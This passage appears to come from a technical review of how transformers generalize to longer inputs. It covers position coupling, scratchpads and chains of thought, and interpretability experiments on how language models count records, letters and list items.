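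Two theoretical papers from 2026 show how the representation of a position can break down. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* studies attention heads that must look a fixed number of positions back. With learned position vectors, such a head finds its target only by chance on long enough inputs, and interpolating or rescaling the trained vectors doesn't fix this.

The experiments in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) use a table that gives every position past the trained range the same vector, so an attention head can't tell these positions apart or follow a target that moves with the length of the input.

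Coupling avoids these failures without making the address code extrapolate, because the random starts ensure that training covers every ID in the table.

Coupling would be hard to apply to counting or nesting without giving away the answer. In a string of identical letters, IDs that start at 1 give the running count. In a bracket string, giving each closing bracket the ID of its partner would solve the matching problem. For tasks where the right IDs depend on the input, Golowich and colleagues train the network to predict the IDs as it writes, and they report significant length generalization. But the network then has to compute each ID, so it could again need a state that grows with the input.

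The designer must also know which tokens correspond. Cho and colleagues limited their method to tasks with explicit structure and left open how a network might discover the couplings in ordinary text. McLeish and colleagues didn't test their networks on natural language.

The evidence for an addressing failure is also indirect. Coupling changes the whole of training, so a coupled network may learn a different procedure instead of repairing the one that fails without coupling. Cho and colleagues examined attention patterns but not hidden states, and no published experiment seems to have probed or edited a coupled network's hidden states. Such experiments could test whether the carry is still readable, and still affects the next digit, at the 150th place in a network trained on 30-digit numbers.

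Another test could take the network that was trained on 10 digits and became unreliable past 70, and block its attention to everything except the five relevant digits and any marker tokens it needs. If accuracy returned, the codes for the digits and the carry would be sound, and competition from other tokens would be the likely cause of the failure. If it didn't, the fault would lie in the codes or in how the network combines them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* separates length from addressing in another way. It trains networks on inputs of up to size 32 and tests them up to size 256, but the longer inputs contain no new addresses, so unfamiliar addresses can't cause the errors.

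## Scratchpads and chains of thought

Position coupling helps a network find the next digit, but the network still has to hold any state, such as a carry or a count, in its activations. A scratchpad moves that state into the text. The model writes intermediate results before its answer and reads them in later steps like any other part of the input. A chain of thought is a free-form scratchpad, which many current models can produce before they answer.

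### What writing a state down changes

Suppose a network's internal representation of a running count of 37 is slightly off. When the network writes "37", it picks one token and discards the rest of the vector. At the next step, the first layer receives the usual learned vector for that token, so the small error is gone.

How much this rounding helps depends on the size of the noise. Suppose each step adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts. If the noise accumulates over 100 steps, its standard deviation grows to 1, and the nearest whole number is right only 38% of the time. If the network rounds after every step, a step fails only when its own noise exceeds 0.5, and all 100 steps succeed more than 99.99% of the time. But with noise of 0.3 per step, almost one step in ten fails, and the final count is right about 13% of the time with or without rounding. Later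 steps also build on a written mistake, as they do in looped models, because it is as definite as a correct value.

Writing out each state of a sequential procedure also gives the network more layers for the computation. Each written state re-enters at the first layer, so later states don't have to lie in ever deeper layers. Each update can use the whole network, and the number of updates grows with the text. Zhou and colleagues compare this to an outer loop around a network that can't run loops internally.

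### Parity with and without a scratchpad

To find the parity of a string in a single pass, a transformer may have to count the ones, and that count grows with the string. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, networks without a scratchpad did no better than chance at this task on strings five or more digits longer than those in training.

The scratchpad uses index hints, the labels described earlier for addition. For example, the string 00110 becomes a0b0c1d1e0. The network then writes the label of each 1 and the parity so far, using + for even and − for odd.

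| Written so far | Next operation | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | Start with an even count | + |
| + | Find the first 1 and copy its label | c |
| + c | Switch the sign | − |
| + c − | Find the next 1 after label c | d |
| + c − d | Switch the sign | + |
| + c − d + | Find no further 1 | end |

The written state has only two values, and each new sign depends only on the previous sign. Some networks trained on strings of up to 30 digits were perfect on 50-digit strings, and all networks trained on up to 40 digits were perfect on them.

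In reversed addition, the answer also serves as a scratchpad, because the latest digit of the sum reveals the carry. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 50-digit additions with the longest possible chain of carries (381 + 619 is a three-digit example). With index hints and reversed digits, most networks trained on more than 40 digits solved them perfectly. With index hints and ordinary digit order, the networks generalized to random additions, which mostly have short carry chains, but not to these harder ones. They improved when the training data contained carry chains of every length.

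### Why the format matters

Early studies showed that scratchpads don't always help. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, found that pretrained models generalized much better to longer problems when the prompt contained worked examples with a scratchpad. The parity problems described a series of coin flips, and the scratchpad had one step per flip. For a variable-tracking task, the model copied the program and added each new value as a comment. Fine-tuning with these scratchpads affected the two tasks differently, perhaps because the pretrained model already generalized well on the coin flips but not on the programs. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, found that the benefit also depends on the scratchpad's format.

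Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how simple each written step is for a transformer. They define a small programming language, RASP-L, in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops and allows only simple operations on positions, such as moving to the next one. They conjecture that a transformer tends to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out shorter programs that work only on short inputs.

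The conjecture also explains why a scratchpad can hurt performance. A network needs only a short program to name the most frequent letter in a string, and networks without a scratchpad generalized well on this task. Adding a scratchpad that seems natural to people but requires a longer program slowed training and made the final answers less accurate. The effect was similar whether the scratchpad required the network to sort the letters or kept them in their original order.

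Finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so the conjecture can't predict exactly how far a network will generalize. The conjecture also concerns which tasks networks learn, and doesn't imply that their weights implement these programs.

### What still grows with length

A scratchpad makes the text longer. The parity format uses two scratchpad tokens for every 1, so a 500-digit string with equal numbers of ones and zeros needs about 500 scratchpad tokens on top of 1,000 tokens of labelled input. Attention then has to operate over more tokens, and later steps may use position IDs that training didn't cover.

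The network also has to find the next item, which is harder when items repeat. In Zhou and colleagues' copying experiments, networks trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly when every token in a string was different. They could find the token they had just copied in the input and then copy the one after it. This method didn't work when the strings contained only two different symbols, and the networks failed on longer strings. Index hints solve the problem by giving repeated digits different labels.

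Golowich and colleagues tested how much the search for the next digit matters when a network computes parity with a scratchpad. They trained networks on strings of 10 to 40 digits with their method, which predicts coupled position IDs. Networks did much worse on longer strings when trained instead with ordinary position vectors and random starting positions, or with rotary encoding and a method that skips over position IDs. The written state was the same in all three cases, so a scratchpad can fail because the network can't locate the next digit.

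Written numbers can also leave the trained range. If each number is a single token, a network trained to count to 50 may never have learned to write "51" or to add one to it. If the network writes numbers as digits, every token appeared in training, but it may not have learned to put a 7 in the tens place. A written remainder avoids this problem because it can take only a fixed set of values. But the transformers that wrote out partial sums in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* still failed on longer sequences, perhaps because of their untrained position vectors.

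### Finding one record at a time

Large models write their own chains of thought, without labels designed to make each step easy. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, examined whether this text works in a similar way. They scattered 1 to 20 records, each giving a city's score in an audit, through essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, and asked models to count the records. They compared direct answers with reasoning in 12 model groups. Ten groups used the same model with reasoning on and off, and the other two paired separate models.

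In 1,000-token passages, direct answers had a median accuracy of 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Averaged over all counts and lengths, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group.

Shan and colleagues then looked inside Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using passages of about 10,000 tokens. They measured how widely a head spreads its attention over N records as

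coverage = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ) / N,

where pⱼ is record j's share of the head's attention to all the records. Equal attention to ten records gives 100%, and attention to only one gives 10%. For direct answers, the heads selected for broad attention to the records had an average coverage of 81% in Qwen and 80% in Gemma. During reasoning, other heads concentrated on the next record to be listed. In one example, a Qwen head gave that record 89 to 92% of its attention to the records at each of three steps.

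Both kinds of head affect the answer. Switching off the selected heads during direct answers changed the reported count by an average of 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4% and 6% for random heads in the same layers. During reasoning, switching off the heads that find the next record raised the rate at which the model missed it by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 points for random heads.

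### States in the passage and in the reasoning text

Shan and colleagues tested how clearly the states encode progress by averaging the activations for the first record, the second, and so on, then assigning new states to the nearest average. In Qwen, this identified a record's number correctly 46% of the time from its state in the passage and 98% of the time from the state at the matching item in the reasoning text, compared with 10% for guessing.

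The 98% comes from favourable cases, since the team used only passages with ten records and reasoning texts that were correct, complete and numbered consecutively. The states may therefore partly reflect the written numbers. Without this selection, accuracy in the reasoning text was 59% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma, compared with 46% and 40% in the passage. In lists without numbers, accuracy was 70% for Qwen and 48% for Gemma. The states therefore seem to carry some information about progress even without written numbers, although an item's position in the text may contribute to this accuracy.

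The team also used unnumbered lists to test whether these states guide the model. They replaced one item's states with those of the next item, for example the fifth item's with the sixth's. If the states guide the model, it should then skip the sixth record and list the seventh. Across three starting points, Qwen did this in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the team copied an item's own states back into place, Qwen skipped ahead in 0 trials and Gemma in 2. After a successful skip, the models nearly always continued with the correct following record.

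Shan and colleagues interpret this as an internal counter that the model updates as it writes. But they acknowledge that the copied states contain the city's name and score as well as the model's progress. The model could therefore have found that city in the passage and moved on to the next record without using a number. Repeating the swap with the same cities and only the progress changed would separate the two explanations.

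The final answer depends on the written reasoning. With the reasoning text kept fixed, erasing the states of the records in the passage left accuracy at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. Erasing the states of the reasoning text reduced it to 1% and 15%, respectively. For numbered lists, the model may simply copy the last number.

Writing the list also seems to help without special training for reasoning. With reasoning switched off and instructions to list the records as bullet points, Qwen produced a perfect list and total for 297 of 300 passages with up to ten records, and Gemma did so for 229. The team also trained small transformers from scratch to count up to ten target letters in a shuffled text. The one that learned to list the letters first reached 95% accuracy, and the one that answered directly reached 21%, but the team trained only one network of each kind.

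### Crowding in direct answers

Shan and colleagues' direct-answer experiments provide a measurement that was missing from Dai and Fan's tests of longer strings. At the token just before the answer, they compared the distance between the average states for neighbouring counts with the variation among states for the same count:

relative noise = spread within a count / distance between neighbouring averages.

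In both models, this ratio was about eight times as high for counts of 8 to 10 as for counts of 1 to 3, mainly because the average states were closer together at the higher counts. The distance between them shrank by a factor of about 18 in Qwen and 9 in Gemma, while the spread changed much less.

This is direct evidence of crowding, but these counts are surely common in training data, so unfamiliar counts can't be the cause. A head that averages evenly over the whole passage doesn't explain it either, because the passages had the same length, so the gaps would stay equal. If a head attends only to the records and the network encodes the count N as 1/N, the gaps shrink about 30-fold over the same range. In a logarithmic code, they shrink about fivefold. The measured changes lie between these two, so they fit a code that compresses larger counts, but they don't identify which one. The measurements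 also don't show whether the model uses these distances to choose its answer.

### Long passages still cause errors

Reasoning became less reliable in longer passages even when the number of records stayed the same. With five records, Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy when reasoning fell from 100% at 1,000 tokens to 43.3% at 20,000, and Nemotron Nano v2-9B's fell from 100% to 33.3%. An unfamiliar count can't explain these errors. The models more likely missed records or listed the wrong text as the passages got longer.

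Small error rates add up over many steps, as they do in looped models. Shan and colleagues modelled accuracy on N records as (1 − γ)ᴺ, where γ is the probability that any one step fails, independently of the others. They added a constant for failures unrelated to N and fitted a different γ to each passage length. The formula predicted median accuracy for values of N left out of the fit with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points, but this doesn't prove that steps fail independently.

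Two larger models were also tested on passages of up to 100,000 tokens. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B averaged 98.0% on the shorter passages, but its overall average of 72.7% implies only about 50% on passages of 25,000 tokens or more. The corresponding figures for Gemma-4-31B are 98.8% and about 78%. Qwen's original context window was 32,768 tokens, and the test didn't use the usual method for extending it, so unfamiliar positions may have caused some of Qwen's errors.

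The reasoning text also caused failures. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen answered correctly in 14 of 30 trials with reasoning and 22 of 30 without it. In 12 of the reasoning trials, it reached the 4,096-token output limit, usually while repeating phrases.

### Splitting a list into countable parts

A model that can count short lists internally could divide a long list into short ones and write down each count. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, tested this with lists such as "apple, apple, apple". They used vertical bars to split each list into parts short enough for the model to count reliably, then asked it to count each part and add the counts. The table shows accuracy on the longest lists they gave each model.

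| Model | Items | One list, direct answer | One list, written steps | Split list, direct answer | Split list, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama3-8B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemma3-27B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

For most of the models, written steps alone brought no clear gain, and splitting alone often reduced accuracy. Gemini was an exception, perhaps because it reasons before answering even when the visible answer is only a number.

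The internal counter explains why both changes were needed. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports that lower layers encode small counts and higher layers encode larger ones, so a long list could exhaust the available layers. Hasani and colleagues copied activations from single tokens into an otherwise empty counting prompt to see which number the model would give. In split lists, this number restarted after each bar, and the last item or comma in each part carried that part's count. Erasing these tokens' states made the model much less likely to write the correct count for the part.

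When lists were split into parts, some models that didn't write out steps gave the largest part's count instead of the total. This accounted for 43.6% of Llama's errors and 13% of Qwen's on split lists of 11 to 30 items. When models wrote out steps and counted the parts correctly, they added the counts correctly 86 to 100% of the time, so most errors came from counting the parts.

Those errors became more frequent in longer lists, although the parts stayed short. Qwen's accuracy on split lists with written steps was 95% for 11 to 20 items. A list of 41 to 50 items has about three times as many parts. If each part were equally likely to cause an error, accuracy would fall to about 0.95³, or 86%, but it actually fell to 24%. The internal counter's limited range therefore can't explain the whole decline. Finding the end of the right part probably also becomes harder as the number of parts grows.

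### Whether reasoning creates the count

Reasoning could help by building a count that the model didn't have, or by helping the model use one that its activations already contained. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in seven models. They showed a model one letter per turn and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. The main test used 40 letters with a difference of about four, such as 22 As and 18 Bs.

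To measure how much each letter influenced the answer, they fitted the formula

y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where y is the model's preference for A over B, and xᵢ is 1 if letter i is an A and −1 if it is a B. In an exact count, every letter has the same weight wᵢ. The direct answers instead depended mostly on the last few letters and were usually no better than guessing. With reasoning, accuracy improved and the weights became nearly equal.

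Even with reasoning, the final token still attended mainly to the first and last letters, so the improvement didn't come from the final token spreading its attention more evenly over the original letters. In the examples that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went through the letters again, wrote intermediate counts and then attended to those counts. The reasoning text also grew with the number of letters. This favours the idea that reasoning builds the count, but the examples were selected and the team made no interventions. They also didn't probe the activations for a count before reasoning began, and they acknowledge that one could already have been present.

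Other studies did find such a count. Venkatesh concludes that the information exists but doesn't reach the output correctly. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues also locate single-digit counting errors at the output stage. Those failures may differ from the one in Xue and colleagues' task, which requires a running comparison of two mixed letters over many turns.

Shan and colleagues' results suggest a possibility between the two. When models answered directly, a linear probe could predict a record's number from its state in the passage with an R² of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma, but matching each state to the number with the nearest average state was right less than half the time. The models thus had an approximate count but perhaps not an exact one. Listing the records could make this existing count exact.

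### When reasoning doesn't help

Dai and Fan found that reasoning gave no median gain in counting identical letters across 77 pairs of models. The large gains in counting city records don't necessarily contradict this, because the next item is easier to find in that task. After listing Seoul, the model can search for the record that follows Seoul, but after copying the 50th "a", it has nothing in the text to distinguish the 51st from its neighbours. The same difficulty made copying two repeated symbols fail in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, and it fits the lack of gain from written steps on most of Hasani and colleagues' unsplit lists. Vertical bars provide landmarks, but a model still has to count internally between them.

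A direct test would compare counting identical letters with counting equally long lists of distinct items, with and without reasoning. If reasoning helped only with the distinct items, difficulty finding the next item would be the likely cause of the failure on identical letters. If it helped with neither, the problem would more likely lie in updating the count or in the length of the text.

### When text can replace an internal state

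A scratchpad can replace an internal state if the written state uses only familiar values, or new values that the model can build from familiar digits with a learned rule. The next state must also depend only on the written state and a small amount of input that the model can find at any length. Parity with index hints meets these conditions as long as training covers the labels. So does tracking five objects through labelled swaps, since each new arrangement takes only five tokens to write. A stack of open brackets is harder because the written state gets longer with depth, and the model has to copy many repeated symbols.

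Success with a scratchpad doesn't prove that a distorted internal state caused the original failure. Writing a state as a token rounds it, but also gives the network more layers of computation and can guide its search. To isolate the effect of rounding, an experimenter could train two versions of a model that take the same number of steps, one that writes each state as a token and one that passes the activation vector directly back to the first layer. If only the version without tokens failed on longer inputs, and replacing its vector with a clean one for the same state restored the correct answer, drift in the representation would be the likely cause.
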